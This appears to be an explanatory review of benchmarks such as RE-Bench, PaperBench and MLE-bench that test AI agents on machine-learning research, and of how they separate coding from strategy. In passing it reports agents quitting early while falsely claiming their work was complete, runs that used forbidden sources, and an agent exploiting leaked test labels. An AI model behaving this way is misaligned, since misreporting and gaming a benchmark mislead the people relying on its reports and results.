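# Execution and Strategy in Benchmarks of AI Research Agents, 2024 to 2026

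## What the benchmarks measure and how they separate execution from strategy

Benchmarks of AI research agents are sets of machine-learning research tasks that an AI system attempts on its own, each with a fixed scoring method. The tasks resemble the work of people who build AI systems, such as making a model train faster, raising a classifier's accuracy, or rebuilding the experiments in a published paper. Two early examples appeared in 2024. RE-Bench has seven research-engineering tasks that human experts also attempted, and MLE-bench has 75 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on replicating 20 conference papers from scratch.

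If AI systems could do AI research, progress in AI might become self-reinforcing. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal* that AI companies track this ability in their safety frameworks and that forecasts of very capable AI depend on it. Early results suggested that agents could match people at writing, running and tuning experiments but fell behind at choosing approaches and changing plans over a long attempt. Testing that claim requires a benchmark that measures these skills separately, and few early benchmarks were designed to do this.

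### The research loop

One small example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error as fast as possible on eight graphics processors (GPUs). METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator of AI systems, has analysed the contest.

Suppose an agent takes over a training script that needs ten minutes to reach its target. It suspects that the optimizer, the rule that updates the model after each batch of text, wastes steps, so it decides to work on that first. It writes the change and starts a run, which crashes. After it fixes the bug, the next run reaches the target in nine minutes. In the log, the agent sees that the error fell quickly at first and then levelled off. It must now choose whether to shrink the updates towards the end of training, leave the optimizer alone and look for slow code elsewhere, or repeat the run to check that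 the one-minute gain was not luck. The agent then repeats this process, perhaps dozens of times, until the budget runs out.

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle in much the same way: an agent proposes a direction, implements it, observes the result and decides how to proceed. The last step can be very simple. Autoresearch, one of the agents tested in *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), keeps a change only if it improves the score. Others maintain a tree of partial solutions and return to earlier branches.

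### Agents, budgets and scores

An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that a test of an agent always tests both together. For this reason, Li and colleagues ran all seven models in the same scaffold for their main comparison.

The scorer is the program that measures what the agent submits. In the speedrun, it would time the training and check the final error. Many benchmarks show the agent its score on one set of data while it works but compute the final result on a hidden set, so that the agent gains nothing by fitting the data it can see. Replicating a paper yields no single number to measure, so Starace and colleagues use a language model to judge attempts against a detailed rubric.

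The benchmarks limit agents' work in different ways. Li and colleagues give each task between two and twelve hours of clock time. Zou and colleagues allow 100 experiments per run, however long the agent deliberates between them. Jaffe and Sherburn allow 40 hours of GPU time within 120 hours of clock time. The type of limit affects what the benchmark rewards. With a time limit, an agent that codes quickly gets more attempts, whereas a cap on experiments makes it more important to choose each one well.

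To compare tasks with different units, benchmarks convert raw results into a normalised score. A common recipe puts the starting point at 0 and a human expert at 1. If the starting script takes ten minutes and the expert's takes six, an agent that gets down to eight scores 0.5. But there are other recipes, and they give very different numbers for the same work. Take a task where the weakest supplied method reaches 60% accuracy, the best human method 80% and the agent 70%:

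- Jaffe and Sherburn's scale runs from the naive method at 0 to the expert at 1, so the agent gets 0.5.
- Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, place the best human method at 0.5 to leave room above it, and the agent gets 0.25.
- Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, divide the agent's result by the published one, which gives 0.875.
- Zou and colleagues divide the gain by the whole range of the metric, here 0 to 100%, which gives 0.1.

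A score of 0.5 from one benchmark therefore says nothing about a score of 0.5 from another.

An agent's score also varies from run to run. If three runs at a task score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the average is 0.47 and the best-of-3 is 0.9. A user can expect the average from one attempt, but getting the best-of-k result requires running k attempts and having a scorer that can pick the best one. The best-of-k result cannot fall as k grows. In Anthropic's worked example of a pass-or-fail task, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 42% chance of succeeding in all of three attempts and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

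Human baselines involve the same choice between average and best results. Jaffe and Sherburn compare a model's average over six runs on each task with the best attempt among at least two experts, which is a stricter test for the model than comparing averages. Best-of-k has a further drawback for measuring strategy, because the scorer selects the best attempt and so does part of the choosing that the agent should have done.

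### Where studies draw the line

Execution means turning a chosen idea into a correct, working experiment by writing the code, finding the bugs and getting the run to finish. Strategy means choosing what to try, in what order and with what resources, and changing course when results come in. In the speedrun example, suspecting the optimizer counts as strategy and repairing the crash counts as execution. Tuning, which means adjusting a known method's settings, falls between the two and is hard to classify.

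Papers use different terms for execution and strategy. Jaffe and Sherburn distinguish implementation from research taste, which includes the choice of problem. They measure a narrower skill, experimental taste, which is the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them once someone else has supplied the problem. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) divides AI research work into engineering and non-engineering tasks.

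The benchmarks differ more in design than in terminology. Starace and colleagues separately grade the code, whether it runs, and whether its results match the published ones. The paper being replicated supplies the method, so all three grades mostly measure execution. Li and colleagues score three stages of the research loop: what the agent pursued, whether its changes worked, and how it used feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn have one agent choose what to try and another write the code.

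Zou and colleagues give all their agents the same code editor and experiment runner and vary only how the agents decide what to try next. Every agent also runs on the same language model, so "strategy" in their study is mainly a property of the scaffold, such as whether it searches greedily or keeps several branches open. Results about the scaffold's strategy may not apply to the model's own judgment. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) instead can give agents a hint describing the next improvement, in a form ranging from pseudocode to something like a paper, which leaves them mainly the work of implementing it.

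### Why tuning is the disputed case

Most machine-learning methods have hyperparameters, settings that someone chooses before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the model) or the batch size (how many examples go into each update). Finding good values takes experiments, and researchers disagree about what kind of skill this is.

Lyu and colleagues class tuning as engineering, along with data processing, debugging and model selection, but their rules divide tuning into two kinds. The agent must keep settings that all methods share, such as batch size or the number of passes through the data, within protected ranges. In a task about optimizers, however, it may change the learning-rate schedule, because the schedule is part of the method under study.

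METR's scale for speedrun contributions runs from shallow to breakthrough, with tuning at the shallow end. Lowering a cap on the model's outputs from 30 to 15 still counts as an idea, though an obvious one. Jaffe and Sherburn go further and assign tuning to the agent that makes the choices. If the coding agent cannot run an experiment with the hyperparameters it received, it must report a failure rather than substitute others. *AgentHPOBench* (2026) makes the fullest case for tuning as strategy, which it treats as diagnosis and the planning of successive trials. Its agents work in real research repositories and use the metrics and logs to choose the next configuration.

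Each view is right for some kinds of tuning. An agent that launches forty runs with forty learning rates and keeps the best one needs hardly any judgment. If it can launch only four, it has to read each training curve closely and work out which setting is causing the problem. Whether tuning demands strategy depends a good deal on how many runs the agent can make, which differs from benchmark to benchmark.

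One way to avoid the disagreement is to measure tuning by itself. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a control in which the same agent attempts the tasks once with full freedom and once with permission only to tune, with twelve hours on eight GPUs in both cases. Any gap between the two results comes from something other than tuning. The starting points affect this comparison, because ten of the twenty had already been tuned in the source papers and an agent has less to gain from tuning those again.

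### Why a final score mixes the skills

Two hypothetical agents start the speedrun task with the ten-minute script. The first quickly settles on a new optimizer that could cut the time to six minutes. But a mistake in its code leaves some GPUs idle, and the agent spends most of its budget looking for the cause before submitting a script that takes eight minutes. The second agent never comes up with the optimizer. It implements every change correctly on the first attempt, but the changes are minor adjustments to settings that each save a few seconds. Its final script also takes eight minutes.

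Both runs score 0.5. Better programming would have fixed the first and better strategy the second, but the score doesn't show this difference. Averaging over many runs doesn't help, because the average still combines both kinds of failure. Lyu and colleagues raise this objection to machine-learning engineering benchmarks in general, which in their view mix the choice of method with implementation and tuning.

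The skills can also compensate for each other. An agent that codes fast can try more ideas before time runs out, so bad choices matter less. One with good judgment may favour ideas that need little code. Even a large improvement in final scores between models therefore doesn't show which skill improved unless the study recorded the intermediate steps or held one skill fixed.

### What each kind of study can isolate

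In timed attempts, agents and human experts work on the same tasks. The results show how an agent's progress compares with a person's, and sometimes how the gap changes as both get more time, but they don't separate execution from strategy unless the task supplies the method, as replication does. Kaggle competitions allow comparison with a much larger group of people, everyone on the competition's leaderboard, but each score still combines the two skills. The NanoGPT speedrun has a dated history of records, each with its code and usually a description. Researchers can start an agent from a known point in that history, classify how deep its ideas go, or give it the next idea to test only its coding.

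Step-by-step records can show when an agent found its best direction, how often its code failed and whether it kept its gains, but the scores don't reflect ideas the agent never tried. Having a second agent do the coding, the same one for every model and human expert, comes closest to holding execution constant. However, the model or expert choosing what to try never sees the code and has to rely on reports.

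Benchmarks that use whole research projects test execution and strategy together. Garikaparthi and colleagues keep a published paper's data, evaluation scripts and baselines but remove its method, so the agent has to come up with one and make it work. The agent needs both skills to succeed, so a failure can come from weakness in either.

In all these designs, the agent receives its problem. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) leaves more of the choice to the agent. It reads a recent paper, proposes five cheap experiments, forecasts each result and ranks the experiments before any are run. A separate agent then attempts all five, so the first agent's judgment can be checked even on the ideas it thought least worth testing.

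## Timed attempts by agents and human experts

The evidence that AI agents outscore human experts at first but fall behind as the time allowance grows comes mainly from two benchmarks. RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues published in 2024, gave agents and experts the same open-ended engineering problems. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, asked both to replicate published research. The two benchmarks measured this pattern in different ways, and only PaperBench followed individual attempts for longer than a working day.

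### RE-Bench and its time budgets

According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, the seven tasks include speeding up a kernel (a small program that runs on a GPU), fine-tuning the older language model GPT-2 to answer questions, and running an experiment on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance changes with its size and the amount of training. The tasks have no single right answer, and better solutions earn higher scores. More than 60 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. The agents ran on OpenAI's o1-preview and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released in 2024.

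With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. On some tasks the agents were as skilled as the experts and much faster. For example, agents could write custom kernels in Triton, a programming language for GPUs, more quickly than any of the experts.

Stanford HAI defines these budgets as the time limit per run multiplied by the number of runs, so an agent can spend 32 hours on sixteen two-hour runs and keep the best one. The experts' attempts lasted eight hours each, so the human result at 32 hours is the best of four attempts, mostly by different people.

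This way of counting can make the curves cross even if nobody works for long. Suppose four experts score 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 in eight hours each, while every two-hour agent run scores between 0.5 and 0.7. With an eight-hour budget, the agent leads, with perhaps 0.65 for the best of four runs against 0.55 for the average expert. With 32 hours, the best of the four experts has 1.2 and the agent still has at most 0.7. The experts overtake the agent because their scores vary more.

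In RE-Bench, the experts had already caught up with the agents by the end of a single attempt, which shows people making steady progress over a working day. Their two-to-one lead at 32 hours is weaker evidence of persistence because it depends on choosing the best of several people's attempts. Experts differ in training and habits, so a few more attempts may well include an unusually good one. An agent that takes the same approach in every run gains little from running again. This lack of variety would be a weakness in strategy, but a different one from failing to change plans during an attempt.

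### Rebuilding a paper from scratch

Starace and colleagues built PaperBench from 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had selected for talks or special mention. They excluded papers that needed several machines, closed models or new data from human participants. Agents can search the web but must not look at the paper authors' own code. In 10 of 646 runs, an agent used a forbidden source, and the researchers set those scores to zero.

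The agent submits its code with a script that should run every experiment. After the attempt, the researchers run the script on a fresh machine so the agent cannot earn credit for results it typed in by hand.

The paper supplies the method, but the agent has to decide how to spend its time. Its instructions are to do the most important parts first, since it may not finish everything. It never sees the marking scheme, so it has to work out from the paper which parts matter most. PaperBench therefore tests prioritization, which is one part of strategy, as well as a great deal of execution.

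The marking scheme is a rubric, which two research engineers drafted for each paper and one of the paper's authors checked. It has the form of a tree. At the top is the replication of the whole paper, which divides into experiments and then into ever smaller requirements. At the bottom are items that a judge can pass or fail, each small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 of these items, of three types:

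- Code items (3,674) ask whether the source code appears to implement something correctly.
- Execution items (4,076) ask whether the script actually ran a particular experiment.
- Result items (566) ask whether the output agrees with a finding in the paper.

Every item and branch has a weight for its importance relative to its neighbours. A branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it, and this repeats up to the top of the tree.

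A hypothetical paper has a main experiment of weight 3 and a follow-up of weight 1. The main experiment has a code item of weight 2, an execution item of weight 1 and a result item of weight 1. An agent writes correct code and the script runs it, but the results don't match the paper's, so the main experiment scores (2 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75. The follow-up has a code item and an execution item of weight 1 each and a result item of weight 2. Only the code is correct, so the follow-up scores 1 / 4 = 0.25. The paper's score is (3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25) / 4 = 0.625, or 62.5%.

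If the script crashes on its first line, the main experiment loses its execution item and its score drops to 0.5. The total becomes (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25) / 4, or about 44%, so an agent could get close to half marks on this paper without completing any experiments.

The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, marks an attempt for about $66, while an expert would need tens of hours. To check it, the researchers marked attempts at five papers themselves and compared the verdicts. The model's F1 score, which combines how often its passes are correct with how many of the true passes it finds, was 0.83. A perfect judge would get 1, and random guessing got 0.49. The judge was most reliable on result items (0.94) and least reliable on code items (0.72), where agents earned most of their points.

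A cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, grades only the code items, without running the code. It needs no GPU and costs about 85% less to grade. o1 scored 43.4% on it, far above its results on the full benchmark. Its scores on the two versions correlated only weakly (r = 0.48), so how well an agent writes code for a paper is at best a rough guide to how well it can replicate the paper.

### Eight researchers and o1

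In the main experiment, Starace and colleagues gave six models up to twelve hours per paper with one GPU, and ran each model three times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score, 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four scored 6% or less.

For the human comparison, the researchers recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were working towards one. Together, the participants made three independent attempts at each of four papers, and the researchers assigned each participant to the papers that participant felt most confident about. They worked part-time for up to four weeks, but after the first week only the best of the three attempts at each paper continued. The researchers counted the hours from timesheets, including time when experiments ran unsupervised overnight.

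One of the four extended attempts ended after 24 hours, so the 48-hour comparison covers only three papers. On those papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, and o1 scored 26.6%. To compare progress over time, the researchers ran o1 for 36 hours and graded its code at several points. o1 led early on, but its score hardly rose after the first hour. The human experts scored little at first, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and overtook o1 after 24 hours.

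Starace and colleagues conclude that o1 is good at writing a lot of code quickly but fails to work out how to improve its submission afterwards. They present this as the same pattern that RE-Bench found. Their conclusion is the clearest early statement of the view that agents fall behind on strategy, but it rests on very few cases.

Three papers are a small sample given how much scores vary between papers. o1 averaged 9.8% on one paper and 46.6% on another in twelve-hour runs with the better of its two scaffolds. A different set of three papers could have changed the gap between o1 and the human experts considerably.

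The comparison also uses the best of three human attempts at each paper but the average of three runs for o1. The benchmark paper's appendix gives the score of every run, so the effect of this difference can be estimated. Counting o1's best twelve-hour run on each of the 20 papers, instead of its average, raises its overall score from 24.4% to 29.8%. An increase of that size on the three shared papers would close about a third of the gap of nearly 15 points, leaving the humans still ahead.

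Participants could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the experiment compared an agent working alone with people who could hand parts of the coding to a similar model. This makes the human result a poor measure of what people can do without AI. However, the comparison may be a better test of strategy, because if both sides had help with writing code, more of the difference would come from what the people added, such as deciding what to test and noticing when a result looked wrong. This is a guess, since the paper doesn't report how much the participants relied on these tools.

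Comparing agents with human experts by money spent can favour agents even where comparing them by time does not. A twelve-hour run of o1 cost about $400 in model fees.

### Writing code and getting it to run

The table gives scores by item type, in percent, for the two strongest models and the human experts. These scores show more clearly where agents lost points. Only the first of the two scaffolds let a model end its attempt at any time.

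| Attempt | Overall | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could stop | 21.0 | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could not stop | 16.1 | 27.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| o1, could stop | 13.2 | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| o1, could not stop | 24.4 | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| o1, could not stop, 36 hours | 26.0 | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| People, best of three, three papers | 41.4 | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

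The agents earned almost all their credit for code that looked right. They rarely got that code to run the intended experiments, and they almost never reproduced a finding. The human experts' scores also fell from code to execution to reproduced findings, but less steeply. The experts scored about 1.7 times as high as o1's longest runs on code items and 2.8 times as high on execution items. These ratios are approximate because the human scores cover only three papers, while the agents' scores cover all twenty.

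This result weakens the claim that agents match people at execution, because by this measure the agents of early 2025 were bad at getting their code to run. In their appendix, Starace and colleagues attribute the low scores to trouble with integrating, testing and running the code, but in the main text they put more weight on the failure to plan.

The two explanations are hard to separate. An agent whose code crashes gets no results on which to base a change of plan, so a flat score after the first hour could come from poor debugging. It could also come from a poor choice about how to spend time, if the agent keeps adding code it has never tested. The agents' submitted scripts ran for an average of only five and a half minutes, although the researchers allowed up to twelve hours, which points towards the second explanation. Many of these scripts can't have contained anything like the full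 set of experiments, and an agent that ran its own script would have had time to notice.

### Agents that stop early

Starace and colleagues read the agents' logs and found that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, even though the prompt told them to keep working until the time ran out. These models reported that they had finished or had met a problem they could not solve, and some claimed that the task asked only for a partial replication.

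The researchers then built the second scaffold, IterativeAgent, which removes the command for ending an attempt and prompts the model at every turn to take only the next step. With this scaffold, o3-mini rose from 2.6% to 8.5% and o1 from 13.2% to 24.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, dropping from first place to second behind o1.

Part of o1's original deficit therefore came from the scaffold. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of early stopping, because the new scaffold also changed the prompts. The researchers think those prompts suited OpenAI's models better, and they suspect that Claude would lead again if they kept the old prompts and removed only the option to stop.

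Deciding when to stop is part of strategy, since it means judging whether more work is worthwhile. But a fairly simple change to the software kept o1 working, which suggests that the problem was how the model understood its instructions. This gives little evidence about whether o1 could choose a good approach. o1 also spent the extra hours mostly on writing more code. Its score on code items more than doubled, but its score on execution items did not improve.

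Early stopping does not explain o1's flat curve either, because the 36-hour runs used the scaffold that prevented it. Tripling the time raised the overall score only from 24.4% to 26.0%. This is the strongest evidence in PaperBench that o1 used long attempts poorly, whether the cause was debugging, planning or both.

Early stopping is still common among much newer models. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 665 runs on AutoLab, a set of 36 research-engineering tasks with time limits of two to twelve hours. The seven models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In 66% of runs the agent ended the attempt itself, typically after about a third of the time allowed. It usually claimed in its last message that the work was complete. Agents checked the clock in only one run in ten.

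The agents tended to stop just after submitting something for scoring, whether or not it had improved their score. The researchers compared these runs with others by the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that point but kept going. The runs that kept going gained another 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline. The researchers also calculated that starting a new run each time an agent quit would add 4.4 points within the same time limit.

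These early endings distort plots of score against time. A benchmark normally carries an agent's last score forward to the deadline, so a run that has ended looks like one that has stopped improving. Zheng and colleagues estimate that early endings caused 28% of the late flattening in AutoLab's curve. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro typically stopped after about a fifth of the allowed time. They gained the least per hour of allowed time but the most per hour they actually worked.

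The other 72% of the flattening came from slower progress in runs that were still going. That slowdown is not necessarily a failure of strategy either. Runs that were further behind made larger improvements when they made any, so some slowing is expected as a run approaches the best scores others have reached.

The effect of the scaffold can depend on the time limit. On *Terminal-Bench*, a test of command-line work, OpenAI's models score much higher in the company's own scaffold, Codex, than in a simpler one, Terminus-2. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) finds that most of this gap disappears when the agents get more time. A comparison at a single time limit can therefore make an agent look weak when its scaffold is only slow.

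### Results with newer models

The early comparisons used models that are now about two years old. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date, and that later models have exceeded such limits within months. Testing whether the limitation seen in the early comparisons still holds would require giving newer agents and people the same tasks at several time limits, including long ones.

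Google has continued to run RE-Bench as part of its safety testing. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company leaves out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access. On each of the other five, the agent makes sixteen two-hour attempts, for a total of 32 hours, and the best attempt counts. On the scaling-law task, the average counts instead because the agent can't see its score.

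In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported an average score of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, on a scale where a human expert's solution scores 1. In one task, the agent has to speed up a language model fine-tuning script that initially takes 300 seconds to run. The human solution reduced this to 94 seconds, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced it to 47.

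These scores are well beyond "promising", since an agent that halves the running time of an expert's solution has outperformed the expert's work on that task. But Google judged that the average score was still too low to suspect that the model could automate the work of a research team. It regards RE-Bench as covering only a narrow part of what AI researchers do.

The scores do not show whether the time budget at which humans overtake agents has changed. Google took its human results from the original study and tested its agents with only one total budget, which gives a single point on the agents' curve. No attempt lasted longer than two hours, a range in which agents already led in 2024. Sixteen short attempts reward an agent for having at least one good idea and coding it quickly, but never require it to rethink an approach after a day of disappointing results. An average score above 1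 also means that the agent beat a reference solution, not that it beat the best of four experts.

No one appears to have repeated PaperBench's human comparison with a model from 2026. One reason may be that the original took participants up to four weeks. A new score would also be harder to interpret, because code for almost all of the 20 papers is online and newer models may have learned from it.

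The recent benchmark most similar to PaperBench is *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which has 93 replication tasks from a range of scientific fields. GPT-6 Astra earned 59% of the available credit but scored above 90%, the threshold for a full replication, on only 13 tasks. It averaged 73% for modelling, 69% for execution and 53% for validation. The two benchmarks use different tasks and rubrics, so their totals are not comparable. But the gap between modelling and execution is small, whereas on PaperBench in 2025 Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35% on code and under 2% on execution. Newer agents usually seem to get their code to run. Their main difficulty is now reproducing a paper's key results and showing that they hold.

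Newer agents also seem to make better use of extra time. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), an agent writes tasks for another model and has to make them suitably difficult. Raising the time limit from 45 minutes to three hours increased the score of the model Kimi K3 from 0.18 to 0.54. To judge how hard a draft is, the agent has to try it on the other model and see how often that model succeeds. The extra time helped because the agent used these results to revise its work, which o1 had seemed unable to do.

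In AutoLab, too, agents gained more from continuing an attempt than from starting again. Zheng and colleagues calculated that moving time from a run in progress to a fresh start would lower scores by 5.8 points.

Neither study shows whether people would have gained more from the same hours. Jaffe and Sherburn come closest to a new human comparison. The best model they tested overtook the experts at choosing experiments, but the experts, unlike PaperBench's participants, could not use AI to help them choose.

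## Kaggle competitions scored against past human entrants

RE-Bench and PaperBench compared agents with small groups of recruited experts. Kaggle provides a much larger human record, because each competition ranks all the teams that entered, sometimes more than a thousand. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 finished competitions and places an agent's result in the original ranking. *ScienceFlow* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard for agents that do machine-learning engineering.

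The best agents won medals in 17% of attempts in October 2024 and in more than 60% by early 2026. But much of that rise came from search procedures that people wrote, so the scores are weaker evidence about the models' own strategy than they seem.

### How an agent wins a medal

Chan and colleagues, who built the benchmark at OpenAI, started from 5,673 completed competitions, dropped those that Kaggle's community had organised, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. The tasks they kept include recognising plant diseases in photographs, detecting insults in online comments and predicting volcanic eruptions. They estimated that an experienced engineer today would need under two hours to produce a sensible solution to each of the 22 low-complexity competitions, two to ten hours for each of the 38 medium-complexity ones, and more than ten hours for each of the 15 high-complexity ones, excluding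 model training time.

An agent gets the competition's description and data, 24 hours, and one GPU. It has to train a model and submit that model's predictions for a test set. Kaggle often keeps the original test answers secret, and in those cases the researchers set aside part of the public training data as a new test set. The agent can check whether its submission has the right format, but it never learns its score. Human entrants often had weeks or months and could typically submit up to five times a day to a public leaderboard that showed them a score.

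The benchmark awards bronze, silver and gold medals by Kaggle's rules, which depend on how many teams took part. With 1,000 teams or more, bronze goes to the top 10%, silver to the top 5%, and gold to the top ten teams plus another 0.2% of the total. In a competition with 2,000 teams, an agent needs to place at least 200th for bronze, 100th for silver and 14th for gold. With fewer than 250 teams, bronze goes to the top 40%, so 24th place out of 60 is enough.

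Kaggle's medal thresholds depend on the number of entrants, so the same relative position can win a medal in one competition and nothing in another. An agent that beats 70% of the field finishes about 600th out of 2,000, well short of a bronze medal, but about 18th out of 60, which earns one. Kaggle varies the thresholds so that a medal represents a similar achievement in every competition. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) doubt that medals are comparable in this way for agents. They also note that the gap between the bronze threshold and the best human score is often less than 3%, so a tiny improvement can decide whether an agent gets a medal.

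The main score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. A perfect score would be rare for a person, since only nine people had won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions when the benchmark came out.

### The first results

The best agent in October 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview running in a scaffold named AIDE, won medals in 16.9% of attempts. In the same scaffold, GPT-4o won medals in 8.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7.6% and Llama 3.1 405B in 3.0%.

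Letting an agent try several times helped a great deal. Chan and colleagues measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts wins a medal. If an agent has made n attempts at a competition and c of them won medals, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The researchers ran o1-preview 16 times on each competition. Suppose two of the 16 runs won a medal, so that pass@1 is 2/16, or 12.5%. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight of the runs, and 3,003 of them leave out both winners. Pass@8 is then 1 − 3,003/12,870, or about 77%. Averaged over all 75 competitions, o1-preview's score rose from 16.9% with one try to 34.1% with eight.

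GPT-4o rose only from 8.7% to 11.8% when it had 100 hours per competition instead of 24, whereas six separate 24-hour tries brought it to 17.0%. The comparison favors the separate tries, because they take 144 hours in total and the scorer picks the best of them. During the long run, AIDE had to pick its own best solution, and it sometimes replaced a medal-winning one with something worse. Still, GPT-4o seems to have made little use of the roughly three extra days. The 2026 models that Zheng and colleagues studied on AutoLab did better by continuing than by starting again.

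Agents did well when a standard approach was enough, but they had trouble fixing bugs and recovering from missteps. In 2024 they were also poor at planning around time and hardware limits, which is part of strategy. Some ran commands that filled the machine's memory or disk, which killed the process and ended the run early. Agents also rarely mentioned how long their code would take. GPT-4o scored about the same with no GPU (9.1%), one GPU (8.7%) and two (10.2%). In several logs from the runs with two GPUs, the agent never tried to use the second one.

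But execution was weak too. Only 55% of GPT-4o's runs in AIDE produced a valid submission, compared with 83% of o1-preview's. Among valid submissions, about 16% of GPT-4o's and 20% of o1-preview's won a medal. Much of o1-preview's lead in medals therefore came from producing valid submissions more often. These results do not fit well with the early view that agents were good at execution and lacked only strategy.

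### Who supplies the strategy

Chan and colleagues also ran GPT-4o in two general-purpose scaffolds, which give the model tools and let it decide what to do. GPT-4o scored 4.4% in OpenHands and 0.8% in MLAB, against 8.7% in AIDE. The share of valid submissions differed much less (52% in OpenHands, 44% in MLAB and 55% in AIDE), so AIDE's advantage came mostly from better solutions.

The company Weco AI designed AIDE for Kaggle competitions. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, describe its procedure as a search through a tree of programs:

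1. The model drafts several complete solutions, each with a short plan.
2. AIDE runs each one and records its score from cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on most of the data and tests it on the rest.
3. AIDE picks the solution with the best score and asks the model for exactly one measurable change to it.
4. If a program crashes, AIDE shows the model the error message and asks for a repair.
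5. The loop continues until the time runs out or the tree reaches its maximum size.

Unlike AIDE, OpenHands and MLAB let the model end its own run. It often did so, sometimes within minutes, even though it was told to keep improving for the full 24 hours.

In AIDE, the model comes up with the ideas, such as which kind of classifier to train, but the software determines how many approaches to draft first, which solution to work on next, how much to change at once and when to stop. These decisions are a large part of strategy, and Weco AI's programmers made them in advance. A medal won with AIDE therefore shows that a model can fill in the steps of a sensible human procedure, but gives much less evidence that it could have devised the procedure itself.

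Later scaffolds contain more human advice. Toledo and colleagues prompt their agents to start with a simple baseline and try more complex ideas later. They also suggest pretrained models, data augmentation (making altered copies of training examples) and ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. According to *ScienceFlow*, the MLE-STAR scaffold searches the web for current methods because agents otherwise rely too much on familiar, outdated ones, and FM Agent starts its search with guidance from experts.

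Once people have written a search procedure, it runs without them and works on all 75 competitions, so a company that wants to automate this kind of work can use it regardless of where the strategy came from. The source of the strategy matters more when generalising from these scores to other research, because the procedure depends on being able to score any solution within hours. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real AI research often lacks a clear metric or even a clear problem statement.

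### The leaderboard up to 2026

OpenAI keeps a public leaderboard for the benchmark. The table lists selected entries and the percentage of their attempts that won a medal at each complexity level. The figure for AIDE differs slightly from the one in the original paper.

| Date | Agent and model | Low | Medium | High | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE, o1-preview | 35.9 | 8.5 | 11.7 | 17.1 |
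| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo, o3 | 55.0 | 22.0 | 21.7 | 31.6 |
| September 2025 | R&D-Agent, GPT-5 | 68.2 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 35.1 |
| October 2025 | Famou-Agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 36.8 | 33.3 | 43.6 |
| December 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.8 | 57.9 | 40.0 | 59.6 |
| January 2026 | PiEvolve, mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3 | 58.8 | 40.0 | 61.3 |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3 | 57.9 | 42.2 | 61.3 |
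| February 2026 | Disarray, several models (uses leaked labels) | 90.9 | 72.8 | 71.1 | 77.8 |

Better scaffolds account for a good part of the rise. Both versions of Famou-Agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for 24 hours, and the newer one, less than three months later, scored 16 points higher. Better models also helped. *MARS* (2026) reports that in the same scaffold, AIRA-dojo, Gemini 2.5 Pro won medals in 20.0% of attempts at the high-complexity competitions and Gemini 3 Pro in 31.1%.

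Disarray's score is not comparable with the others. Its developers reported that the agent uses test answers that leaked into the data, and the leaderboard marks it accordingly. In one competition, the task is to predict which online requests for a free pizza succeeded, and the data include a field for the username of the person who gave the pizza. Anyone who notices this field can predict the outcome perfectly.

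OpenAI lists four competitions with leaks of this kind. Together they are worth 5.3 percentage points out of the 75-competition total, but Disarray leads the best unmarked entries by more than 16. Even if it won all four through leaks and its rivals won none, two thirds of its lead would remain. Unlisted leaks could account for some of the rest. An unmarked result may not be clean either, because the leaderboard relies on developers to report what their agents used.

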